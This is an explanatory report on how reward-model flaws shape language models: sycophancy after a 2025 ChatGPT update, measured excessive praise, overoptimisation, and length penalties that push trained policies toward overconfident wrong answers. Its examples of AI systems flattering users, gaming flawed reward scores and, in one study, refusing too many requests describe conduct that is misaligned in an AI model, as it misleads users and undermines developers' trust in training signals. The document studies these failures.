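The main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points above the frank one. If the weight w is 0.25, the frank answer leads by 0.5 points. If w is 0.75, the flattering answer leads by 0.5. With β at 0.1, as in the earlier examples, a lead of 0.5 points makes an answer

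e^(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ 148

times as likely as an otherwise equal one. Changing the weight would therefore turn a model that is nearly always frank into one that nearly always flatters. OpenAI's accounts give no actual weights, and they describe no version of the update trained without the thumbs signal. Comparing such a version with the released one would show how much the signal contributed.

Experiments support the idea that people reward flattery. In two studies reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the answers of a sycophantic AI about 9% higher in quality than those of a non-sycophantic one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic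 AI, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

But more flattery does not always bring more approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary AI with an "objective" version and two sycophantic ones. People were more satisfied with the ordinary version, which averaged 4.41, than with the objective one, which averaged 3.76, or either sycophantic one. People may dislike bluntness more than they like flattery, or the ordinary version may already have flattered them about as much as they wanted.

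It probably also matters who is being flattered. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, the judges chose the flattering answer only about half the time, but it flattered an opinion someone else had written. A thumbs-up comes from the person who was flattered. If people are easier to sway when an answer praises them, users clicking thumbs-up would favour flattery more than hired judges comparing answers do. Researchers could test this by having both the person who asked a question and a stranger rate the same answers.

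### What OpenAI changed

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said in its April account that it would revise its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction. It later said it would test for sycophancy before each release and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping the release, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and to announce even small updates.

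OpenAI went further with GPT-5, released that August, by using a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on an offline test of sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The two models differed in many other ways, so the reward signal may not account for the whole improvement.

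### Flattery in 2026

The most detailed recent measurements concern excessive praise. Whether praise is excessive depends on what the person has done, since congratulating a five-year-old on a simple sum is different from congratulating an engineer. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, therefore estimate how much praise a contribution deserves, based on its quality and on what one would expect from that person, and subtract this from the praise in the answer:

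excess = praise given − praise deserved

They count a negative result as zero. They applied the measure to conversations in which invented users offered answers to school mathematics, chemistry and economics questions, arguments about moral problems, and profound-sounding nonsense. When one of these users, a therapist, gave a shallow moral argument, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called it "a strong, nuanced answer that most people would not arrive at naturally".

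Excessive praise was far more common in moral reasoning than in chemistry. The automatic measure found it in 53.9% of GPT-5.4's answers about moral problems and 67.7% of those from DeepSeek V4 Flash. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the size of the contrast depends on who judged the answers:

| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Moral reasoning | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic measure | 41.9% | 0.3% |
| Human judges | 29.6% | 5.7% |

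Excessive praise was about 140 times as common in moral reasoning by the automatic measure, but about five times as common by the human judgements. Two of the researchers made those judgements, and two experienced schoolteachers agreed with them only moderately, so the exact rates depend on what a judge counts as excessive. The paper's overall figure for GPT-5.4 is also unclear. The paper gives 15.1%, but the rates for its two equally large sets of conversations, 7.1% and 15.2%, average about 11%.

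The models' praise also depended only weakly on merit. For GPT-5.4, deserved praise rose about 200-fold from the tenth of cases that deserved the least to the tenth that deserved the most, but the praise it gave rose about fourfold.

These measurements describe finished answers, so they cannot show what caused the praise. Human ratings are one possible cause. Raters can easily see that praise for a wrong chemistry answer is undeserved, but they may be less sure about a moral argument, so their ratings might discourage flattery in chemistry but not in ethics. The models could also have learned to praise moral arguments from pretraining text or from examples their developers wrote.

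Sycophancy is similarly uneven in real conversations. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, which makes Claude, used an automatic classifier on about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when people pushed back against Claude's answer and 9% when they didn't.

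Anthropic then created training scenarios from the ways people pushed back about relationships. Its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in tests of relationship advice. Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the drop came from the new scenarios, because many other things changed between the two models.

Newer models are not always less sycophantic. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) rated the sycophancy of 8,830 answers from three generations of Google's Gemini models on a scale from 1 to 5. Sycophancy rose from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 and fell again in 3.0, where the least sycophantic model scored 1.42, almost the same as the 1.43 of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Without special instructions, demands for praise produced the most sycophancy, averaging 3.27. One of the Gemini models under test did most of the scoring, and Keough, three relatives and one other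 person checked a sample, so the results need independent confirmation.

A model that flatters users less can also discourage them too much. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" answers, which are needlessly discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A test that measured only flattery would have missed this increase.

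## Correcting a reward model

Developers who find that a reward model overvalues length or flattery can change its scores, its training data or its internal workings. The correction has worked if a policy trained on the new scores writes better answers. Several recent studies check only whether the reward model itself has improved. That check is easier to run but can give a different result.

### What training does with a fixed score

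The reward model usually stays fixed while the policy trains against it. In the exact solution that Zeng and colleagues give, the trained policy follows this formula:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

The smaller β is, the more strongly training favours high scores. Quality matters only as far as the score reflects it, because the formula does not include quality itself.

Suppose a policy writes three kinds of answer to a question: poor ones that score 0, good ones that score 2, and a rare bad one that the reward model mistakenly scores 3.

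| β | Poor | Good | Overrated | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 11.6% | 83.8% | 4.6% | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 85.5% | 12.9% | 2.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.0% | 24.8% | 75.2% | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 3.0 |

The average score rises in every row, but the share of good answers rises and then falls sharply. Moderate training mostly replaces poor answers with good ones. Stronger training makes the overrated answer dominant, although it made up only 1% of answers at the start.

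Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured overoptimisation in 2022. They used a large reward model as the standard of true quality and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimised a policy harder against one of the smaller models, the policy's quality by the large model's standard first rose and then fell.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reviews several later studies of what affects the turning point and what the policy learns after it. Kwa and colleagues (2024) showed that the penalty for drifting may not help if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Ye and colleagues (2025) found that the best β depends strongly on how reliable the human feedback is, so a setting that is safe for one dataset may not be for another.

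Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when a language model scored answers against a written checklist. Judges without the checklist rated the trained policy above the original only for completeness, and below it for factual correctness, relevance and overall quality. During training, the share of newly credited checklist items that a stronger panel of judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. The quality ratings come from a single training run.

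### How a length penalty can favour mistakes

In all of this work, the reward model's faults stay the same while the policy learns to exploit them. Correcting the reward model changes its faults and can make the policy's answers worse, even with moderate training.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to write each of three answers, and β is 1. The reward model gives longer answers higher scores, so a developer subtracts 3 points from the long answer's score.

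| Answer | Score | Share after training | Score with penalty | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 1 | 9.0% | 1 | 24.5% |
| Long and correct | 3 | 66.5% | 0 | 9.0% |
| Short, overconfident and wrong | 2 | 24.5% | 2 | 66.5% |

Without the penalty, training raises the share of correct answers from 66.7% to

(e^1 + e^3) / (e^1 + e^3 + e^2) ≈ 75.5%

With the penalty, it lowers the share to

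(e^1 + e^0) / (e^1 + e^0 + e^2) ≈ 33.5%

The penalty makes long answers rare, as the developer wanted. But the reward model also overvalued confidence, so once the penalty lowers the long answer's score, the overconfident answer has the highest score, even though its own score hasn't changed. Harder training makes this worse, and at β = 0.1, a model trained on the corrected scores gives the wrong answer more than 99.9% of the time.

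### The length-penalty experiment

Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of failure reward bias substitution. A correction reduces one surface cue, and training then reinforces another cue that the reward model also rewards. They looked for it in a small but otherwise ordinary training run.

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. For each question, the policy wrote four answers, and training made those scoring above the group's average more likely. The researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from an answer's score for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). At each setting, they trained four policies for 600 steps each, using different random seeds.

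They then tested the policies on 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA, which the policies answered in their own words, and 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. On TriviaQA, the policies also had to state how likely each answer was to be correct.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
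| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

With the stronger penalty, answers were a sixth shorter than without one, and the policies were more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA. Their MMLU results did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the correction had worked. Confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed about the same after training without the penalty, so the penalty caused both changes.

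Stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. The chance that the policy was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Sycophancy, measured by how often a policy gave up a correct answer when the user questioned it, did not change consistently.

Confidence probably rose because expressions of doubt take up space. A length penalty encourages the policy to drop them, and Fein and colleagues found that reward models tend to give higher scores to answers without them anyway. But Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether this reward model scored the more confident answers higher. They suggest checking whether its scores rise with stated confidence among answers of the same length to the same question.

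There is stronger evidence that the penalty did harm than that it did so by shifting training towards confidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, but 0.15 of that came from the fall in accuracy, and greater confidence does not by itself make an answer wrong. The policies may have lost something useful as their answers became shorter, which would be overcorrection.

The stronger penalty was also heavy. An answer 34 tokens longer than another loses

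34 × 8 / 100 ≈ 2.7 points

which, by the Bradley-Terry formula, is enough to cancel a predicted preference of 94%. It made the policies write less than the original model did. Training answers could not exceed 256 tokens, so even without a penalty there was little room for them to grow. The milder penalty brought length back to roughly its starting point, and its effect on accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance with four runs.

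Those four runs also leave the size of the harm uncertain. Under the stronger penalty, TriviaQA accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.52. The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of training questions.

The same kind of penalty had a different side effect when Miao and colleagues (2025) used it with three other policies and another reward model. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was that the policies refused too many requests, which is closer to too much caution than to too much confidence. Miao and colleagues illustrated the refusals with examples but did not measure them against a policy trained without the penalty.

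### What a fixed test set leaves out

Standard tests of reward models use pairs of answers collected in advance and count how often the better answer gets the higher score. These tests don't measure which answers a particular policy tends to write, though the effect of correcting the reward model depends on this.

A change to the three-answer example illustrates this. Imagine another policy that writes the same two correct answers, but whose wrong answer is long instead of short and also scores 2. Without a penalty, training gives it 75.5% correct answers, the same as before. Subtracting 3 points from both long answers leaves scores of 1, 0 and −1, and the share of correct answers becomes

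(e^1 + e^0) / (e^1 + e^0 + e^−1) ≈ 91.0%

The same penalty on the same reward model therefore helps a policy whose mistakes are long and harms one whose mistakes are short. Testing the corrected reward model on a set that contains all four answers gives the same result whichever policy the developer plans to train.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general version. They vary only the starting policy and keep the reward model, the correction, the test set and the true quality of every answer the same. Four starting policies lead to four of the outcomes in this table: both kinds of improvement, harmful substitution and overcorrection. No statistic calculated from the test set can distinguish these outcomes, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer.

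| Quality of the trained policy's answers | Other surface cues unchanged | Another surface cue changed |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Same | No effect | Substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The proof uses artificial policies constructed for the purpose, so it shows that a fixed test can't guarantee success, but it doesn't show how often the test misleads. Such tests have some value in practice. Wen and others (2025) trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of error and optimised policies against them. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test correlated with the quality of the resulting policy at 0.75 when they picked the highest-scoring of several answers, and 0.61 when they trained the policy.

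A developer who knows β can partly get around the problem if the test answers are a random sample from the starting policy. Giving each answer a weight of e^(score / β) lets the developer estimate what the trained policy will write. This stops working when training favours answers so rare that the sample hardly includes them, like the overrated 1% in the first example.

Training a policy and reading its answers lets a developer measure, rather than guess, whether quality rose or fell and whether other cues changed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two different starting policies and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy. A short training run is enough, as is having the reward model pick the best of many answers.

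Even then, the test covers only the cues that someone thought to measure. For instance, OpenAI's tests before the April 2025 ChatGPT update did not measure sycophancy. The result also depends on how quality is measured, as the unchanged MMLU results show.

### Two published corrections tested again

Picking the best of many answers takes much less compute than training, and Lamparth and colleagues used it to test two existing corrections for length. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each question, and five reward models were each used to select the highest-scoring answer before and after each correction.

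To correct a reward model for length, Huang and colleagues (2025) fit a curve to the relation between length and score and subtract it from the score. On a set of general requests, this reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But that figure pools answers to different questions, whereas selection and training compare answers to the same question. Among answers to the same question, the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The correlation was now negative for four of the five reward models, so they tended to favour shorter answers.

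The correction had little effect on the chosen answers. In length-adjusted comparisons, the corrected choices beat the uncorrected ones between 48.2% and 51.2% of the time. On school mathematics, the accuracy of one reward model's choices fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Huang and colleagues had reported better results, with policies trained on corrected scores improving by about 7 to 9.5 percentage points on a similar measure.

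The other correction, from Fein and colleagues, finds the direction in a reward model's internal activity that best separates long answers from short ones, and removes it. The corrected choices won more than half of the comparisons for four of the five reward models, with a high of 54.4%, and won 46.2% for the fifth. Three of the researchers who ran this comparison had also developed this method, and they used the rival method at a standard setting without adjusting it to each reward model.

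### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published attempts to correct such biases in reward models or methods that train a policy directly on people's choices.

| Evidence on the quality of the answers | Corrections |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but too few other cues measured | 12 |
| Effect of the correction unclear or not measured | 13 |

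None of the 30 studies reported enough to show that it had removed one bias without shifting training towards another. None measured how confident the trained policies had become, although a length penalty seems likely to affect confidence.

For twelve of the 30, the answers still improved by at least one measure, and a developer might happily accept a small side effect for that. The group of five is also mixed. It includes both of the corrections the researchers had retested, one of which helped with four out of five reward models.

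Results from Bu and colleagues (2025) suggest that how a correction treats length matters more than how thoroughly it removes the influence of length. They balanced the training data so that longer answers no longer won more often. A language model judge preferred the resulting policy to the uncorrected one in 25% of comparisons and preferred the uncorrected one in 45%. They also built a reward model that learned how much length should count for each question. The policy trained with this model won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, and its answers were still shorter than the uncorrected policy's. Some questions need long answers, and a correction that ignores this removes useful information. Each result comes from a single training run.

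### Retraining on altered answers

The most direct way to correct a reward model is to train it on examples where the surface cue is misleading. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs of answers from the Skywork collection in which neither answer had a certain feature, such as jargon. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the answer people had rejected, kept the other answer as preferred, and retrained the reward models on these pairs along with some ordinary ones.

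Average miscalibration, or disagreement with the human majority, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The improvement was very uneven:

| Feature | Change in miscalibration, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| List structure | +4.7 |

The method worked for features that the reward models had favored much more than people did. It made things worse for lists, which the models had favored about as much as people did, and for flattery, which they had favored slightly less. The feature always appears in the worse answer of each new pair, so the reward model learns to penalize it, although the aim is to make the model ignore it. Penalizing lists is a mistake because people usually preferred them.

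He and colleagues made similar pairs from features their automatic search had found, including padding, polished language and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. They also retrained each reward model on the same amount of ordinary preference data, which shows how much of the gain comes from extra training alone. The table gives accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such cues.

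| Reward model | Original | Ordinary data | Targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement. The targeted pairs did better for all three reward models, but by at most about three percentage points. On JudgeBench, which tests judgement more generally, RM-Mistral-7B's score fell from 63.5% to 62.2% with the targeted pairs, and slightly further with ordinary data.

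Neither team trained a policy on the corrected reward models in their main experiments. The closest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues (2026), who also added counterfactual pairs to a reward model's training data, in their case to correct for length, and then trained a policy. According to Lamparth and colleagues, that policy's length-adjusted win rate on a set of general requests was 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for a policy trained on the uncorrected reward model, and its answers were shorter. The gain is large but comes from one small policy, and Kim and colleagues did not report whether confidence or flattery had changed.

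### Switching off features and reweighting the data

Two other methods need no new preference pairs. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) edit a reward model's internal activity as it scores answers. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates this activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They gave a reward model 500 pairs of answers. In each pair, both answers had the same words, but one was formatted with headings, lists and bold text and the other was plain. They then found the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting and set them to zero.

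In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) change how much each training pair counts rather than editing the reward model's internal workings. They trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on the Skywork collection, then sampled many slightly altered versions of it. If the versions that do badly on a training pair also tend to do badly on a group of test questions, giving that pair more weight should improve results on those questions. They used these relationships to calculate a weight for every pair, then trained the reward model again.

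Both teams used RM-Bench, a fixed test that sorts its pairs of answers by style. In the Easy pairs, the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one. In the Hard pairs, the wrong answer is, and in the Normal pairs the styles match. A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three, so the gap between Easy and Hard roughly measures how much style still affects the model's scores. The changes below are in percentage points, and those for switching off features are averages over six reward models.

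| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | Gap between Easy and Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off features | −5.1 | −1.0 | +7.3 | 41.9 → 29.5 |
| Reweighting by difficulty | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | 45.2 → 17.0 |
| Reweighting by difficulty and subject | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | 45.2 → 29.4 |

The losses on Easy pairs are partly a sign of success, because the reward models had been getting some of those pairs right by relying on style. Results on Normal pairs, where style can't help, changed little. None of the methods closed the gap entirely.

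Reweighting by difficulty looks the most effective, but its test was the least independent because Wang and colleagues calculated the weights from RM-Bench's own questions. They intended the weights to lower accuracy on Easy pairs and raise it on Hard ones. On RewardBench 2, which they did not use to calculate the weights, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with weights based on difficulty alone and by 4.3 points with weights that also accounted for subject. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench fell by 0.4 points with the difficulty-only weights and rose by 1.7 points when subject was included. All figures are averages over five runs.

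The simpler version also did much worse on safety questions that a model ought to answer. Because every weight belongs to a particular training pair, the team could trace most of the problem to a small group of pairs, which they confirmed by removing them. This gives weights an advantage over a penalty, whose side effects are harder to trace.

Switching off features has its own side effects when the features come from another model. Sun and colleagues took ten features they had found in a Skywork reward model and switched them off in a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI. Accuracy on Hard pairs rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, which would look like a large improvement on its own, but accuracy on Easy pairs fell from 91.9% to 54.2%. The model was now more accurate on Hard pairs, where the correct answer is the plainer one, so it had probably switched from rewarding formatting to penalizing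 it.

Neither team's main results include a policy trained on the corrected scores. A reward model that no longer rewards formatting may still reward confidence or flattery, and RM-Bench's style categories cover only length and formatting. Training small policies on these reward models could show whether the answers improve. This need not take much compute, since each run in the length-penalty experiment fit on a single graphics processor.

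## What the cases share and where they differ

In every flower and AI case so far, a cue triggers a response even though what usually accompanies the cue is missing. Biologists have two accounts of how this happens in flowers. A more general theory, proxy failure, also covers companies, schools and machine learning. These theories help explain why a bee and a reward model make similar mistakes. What happens after the mistake depends on how each learns, whom the error harms and who can correct it.

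### Copying a flower or exploiting a preference

A deceptive flower may attract insects because it mimics a particular food plant, or because it matches a preference that insects already have. Schaefer and Ruxton (2009), in *Deception in plants*, separate the two and call the second perceptual exploitation, though many biologists call it sensory exploitation. Unlike mimicry, it does not depend on the flower resembling a particular plant.

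Mimicry is easy to confuse with the exploitation of an existing bias. The carnivorous plant *Nepenthes rafflesiana* attracts insects with scents that also occur in flowers, and some researchers concluded that it mimics flowers. Ruxton and Schaefer, in *Alternative explanations for apparent mimicry*, find it more plausible that the plant exploits a bias in the insects, or that it and the flowers arrived at the same scents independently. The lady's slipper, which has many scent compounds, raises a similar problem.

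It can help to know whether the signal or the preference came first. Some plants in the arum family smell of dung and attract dung beetles, partly with a compound called skatole. According to Schiestl and Johnson, family trees suggest that the beetles' preference for skatole is at least 150 million years old, while the plants began to release it only about 60 million years ago. The beetles therefore can't have acquired the preference from these flowers.

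The same plants are also mimics, because they copy dung. Schiestl and Johnson therefore treat the two accounts as compatible, with mimicry as a pattern of resemblance and biases and learning as processes that can produce it. One of their examples is the South African orchid *Disa ferruginea*, which matches the colour of the flower its butterfly feeds on, red in one area and orange in another. When researchers moved orchids between the two areas, the butterflies preferred the colour that matched their local food plant.

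Developers finish a reward model before they train a policy on it, so any preference that the policy exploits was there first. Where the preference came from is more informative. A preference left over from pretraining arose in another context, which is what Schiestl and Johnson mean by receiver bias. A preference for long answers that the reward model learned because people liked thorough ones began as a useful rule. That makes it closer to the bumblebees' preference for violet, if violet flowers really did have the most sugar.

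Mimicry is harder to find on the AI side. A policy that copied the form of answers people liked would be a mimic, and its cues should be about as strong as the ones in those answers. Mimicry can't explain a reward model's preference for triple spaces, which language models rarely write, and it is a poor explanation for flattery that goes beyond anything people asked for.

Jasim, Khudair and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Plant–Animal Communication*, also distinguish cues from signals, and the distinction applies to both systems. A feature is a cue if a receiver can get information from it, and a signal only if it exists in its present form because of its effect on receivers. The length of a pretrained model's answer is a cue. After training against a reward model that favours length, some of the length is there because it raised the score, so it has become a signal. Length was originally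 informative because thorough writers need more words, but training on the score does nothing to preserve the link between length and thoroughness.

### Proxy failure

In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi paid people for dead rats, and later for rats' tails. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but rats without tails began to appear in the city, and some people bred rats for the bounty. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) uses this story to introduce proxy failure. A regulator that can't observe its goal directly rewards or selects agents by a proxy, a measure that stands in for the goal. John and colleagues argue that this creates pressure that makes the proxy a worse guide to the goal.

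The pressure arises only if the proxy has consequences for the agents and there are ways to raise it without advancing the goal to the same degree. It can arise without anyone's intent, as it does with orchids and training algorithms.

John and colleagues mention signals between plants and animals only in passing and leave a full analysis of AI to others. They don't set deceptive flowers beside reward models. Their terms fit both, though not in quite the same way:

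| Term | Deceptive flowers | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The insect | The developer, through the training algorithm |
| Goal | Food | Good answers |
| Proxy | Colour or scent | The reward-model score |
| Agents | Flowers | The answers a policy could give |

The insect judges the flower, decides whether to land, and goes hungry if it is wrong. In AI training, these roles are separate. The reward model scores answers for a developer who wants them to be good, and users receive the answers it scored wrongly. The reward model is therefore closer to the insect's eyes and brain than to the whole insect.

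The two systems also differ in what the receiver can detect. A bee in flight usually can't see whether a flower has nectar, so it goes by colour and scent, and even with better colour vision it would still have to land to find out. A reward model receives the whole answer, including any mistakes in it. Its errors come from failing to recognise quality or giving it too little weight, and a better reward model could in principle correct both.

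The claim that the proxy gets worse has more direct support in AI, where Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured overoptimisation. The orchid studies mostly compare plants, places or treatments over a few seasons. They show that insects visit empty flowers, but they don't track how well a colour predicts food as a deceptive plant spreads. If the plant stays rare among flowers with nectar, the colour may predict food nearly as well as before. John and colleagues allow for this, since they use "failure" to mean any divergence between proxy and goal, however small.

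### Criticism of the theory

The journal also published 20 commentaries on the article. Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, argues that John and colleagues' account is not fully general, and that whether a proxy fails depends on how broadly one looks at the system. Another commentator, Nonacs, objects to the example of peahens that choose mates by their tails, arguing that if a peahen's goal is to have sons that other peahens will choose, picking a mate with a large tail serves that goal directly, so the proxy has not failed.

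John and colleagues reply that proxy failure always depends on the choice of regulator, goal and agents. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory easy to apply and hard to refute. An empty orchid is a failure for the bee but a success for the plant. OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 was a failure if the goal was honest advice, but perhaps a success if the goal was daily use, and the theory gives us no way to tell which was the real goal.

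It also lacks a formal model of the mechanism these fields supposedly share, as John and colleagues acknowledge. They expect failure to be more likely in complex systems, which offer more ways to raise the proxy without advancing the goal, but they call this a hypothesis that still needs rigorous testing. *Understanding Proxy Failure*, which builds on attempts to unify the field, simulates how shortcuts spread through social systems.

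For one part of the theory there is a precise model. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines when maximising a proxy lowers the value that someone really cares about. In one of his examples, true value is the sum of two features, x and y, and limited resources mean that

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

with neither feature below zero. The best possible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Now suppose that the proxy counts only x. Maximising it takes x to about 4.25 and y to 0, so the total is 4.25.

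Whether this is harmful depends on the starting point. The total falls from 6 to 4.25 if x and y both start at 3, but rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if they both start at 2. A poor proxy can still improve a poor starting point, as moderate training on an imperfect reward model does.

Neth takes the general model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), who proved that maximising such a proxy drives every feature the proxy leaves out to its lowest possible value. They also proposed a condition under which the loss must eventually follow. Neth finds this condition too weak, because it guarantees a loss only if the neglected features can fall far enough, and also too strong, because it excludes scales of value with a lowest point, where proxies can still do harm.

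The resemblance between nectarless flowers and the theorem may be partly a coincidence. Let x be a flower's display and y its nectar. Insects choose by display before they land, so under the theorem, selection puts everything into display and nectar falls to zero, because nectar uses resources that could go into display. This energy-saving explanation has less support than the idea that empty flowers promote cross-pollination. If the cross-pollination explanation is right, orchids would lose their nectar even if making it used no resources.

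### Which cases fit which theory

The next table compares the main cases with the theories. For the AI cases, "existing preference" means a preference that the reward model or its trainers had before the policy exploited it.

| Case | Exploits an existing preference | Copies a particular model | Proxy failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elder-flowered orchid | Possibly | No | Yes, but bees soon learn |
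| Donkey orchid | Possibly, in ultraviolet | Yes, peas | Yes |
| Orchids that smell of prey | Probably | Partly | Yes |
| Slipper orchids | Probably, for yellow | Weak evidence | Yes |
| Jargon and false details | Yes | No | Only once a policy learns to use them |
| Leanings from pretraining | Yes | No | Not shown |
| Flattery | Yes, in people | No | Probably |
| Length penalty | Probably, for confidence | No | Yes, in one experiment |

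Proxy failure covers the most cases, partly because its definition of failure is loose. Sensory exploitation is more informative about the AI cases because it draws attention to what the receiver preferred before training began. Mimicry has a clear example only among the flowers, so the donkey orchid, the best example of mimicry, is one of the weaker parallels for a reward model.

The pretraining row is the least certain on the AI side. The researchers who found inherited leanings didn't train a policy to see whether it would exploit them to get high scores for worse answers. Until someone does, we can call such a leaning a bias, but we don't know whether a policy would exploit it as a deceptive flower exploits a pollinator.

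### When a bee stops and a reward model does not

A bee that keeps finding empty flowers changes its behaviour within minutes. A reward model usually stays fixed for a whole training run. The difference is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that food is worth 5 units of energy to a bee and that each visit costs 1. If a share e of the flowers with a certain colour are empty, the bee's average gain from visiting one is

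5 × (1 − e) − 1

This reaches zero when e is 0.8, so following the colour is worthwhile until 80% of the flowers are empty. For comparison, suppose a reward model adds one point to any answer with a certain surface cue, and let e be the share of those answers that are bad.

| Share that is empty or bad | Bee's average gain per visit | Reward model's bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1 |
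| 80% | 0 | 1 |
| 100% | −1 | 1 |

The bonus is the same in every row, even when all the answers with the cue are bad, because the reward model gets no feedback during the training run showing that they are bad.

A real bee would probably leave well before 80%, since it can usually go elsewhere. If other flowers nearby give an average gain of 2 per visit, the colour stops being worthwhile at 40% empty:

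5 × (1 − 0.4) − 1 = 2

Bees also have to estimate the true share from the flowers they try. In the Brazilian experiment, they left after two or three empty flowers of one colour.

The contrast is weaker for hoverflies that lay eggs on orchids, because these flies, like a fixed reward model, get no feedback on their mistakes. But developers can collect new comparisons and update the reward model between runs, or even during one. How similar the two cases are then depends on how quickly the new comparisons reveal the fault. If the people making those comparisons also like the surface cue, updating won't help.

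### Honest flowers nearby

Deceptive flowers depend on flowers that do have food. Without them the insects would starve, move away or stop responding to the signal.

A policy has no such need during training. It can fill its output with overrated answers, and the reward model will score the last one as highly as the first. The formula for the trained policy makes this explicit. If β is 1 and an answer has one extra point, training multiplies its odds by about 2.7 however common it already is:

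| Share of answers with the cue before training | After training |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 99% | 99.6% |

An orchid colour may lose its advantage as it becomes common, although the field evidence for this is mixed. The formula has no term for this effect. In some training methods, an answer is reinforced only if it scores above the average of a group of answers to the same question. Once every answer in the group has the cue, the cue no longer lifts any of them above the average, so training stops strengthening it but doesn't weaken it either.

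Honest examples do matter earlier, while developers are building the reward model. If they later build a new one from people's choices among padded answers, length should be a poorer sign of quality, and the new model may value it less, but only if people notice the padding. A bee in a meadow of empty flowers learns to rely less on the flowers' signals in a similar way, but faster.

### Who bears the cost

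A bee that lands on an empty flower loses time and energy, and it can change its behaviour in response. When a reward model overrates an answer, the loss falls on the user, who gets the bad answer and usually has no direct way to change the score.

John and colleagues argue that pressure on the regulator limits proxy failure. If a company rewards its sales staff for the number of calls they make, the staff may make short, useless calls. If sales fall far enough, the managers have a reason to change the measure, and a company that never changes it may go bankrupt. Similarly, a developer whose chatbot gives bad answers may lose customers. This loss does not affect the reward model itself, but it gives the developer a reason to correct it.

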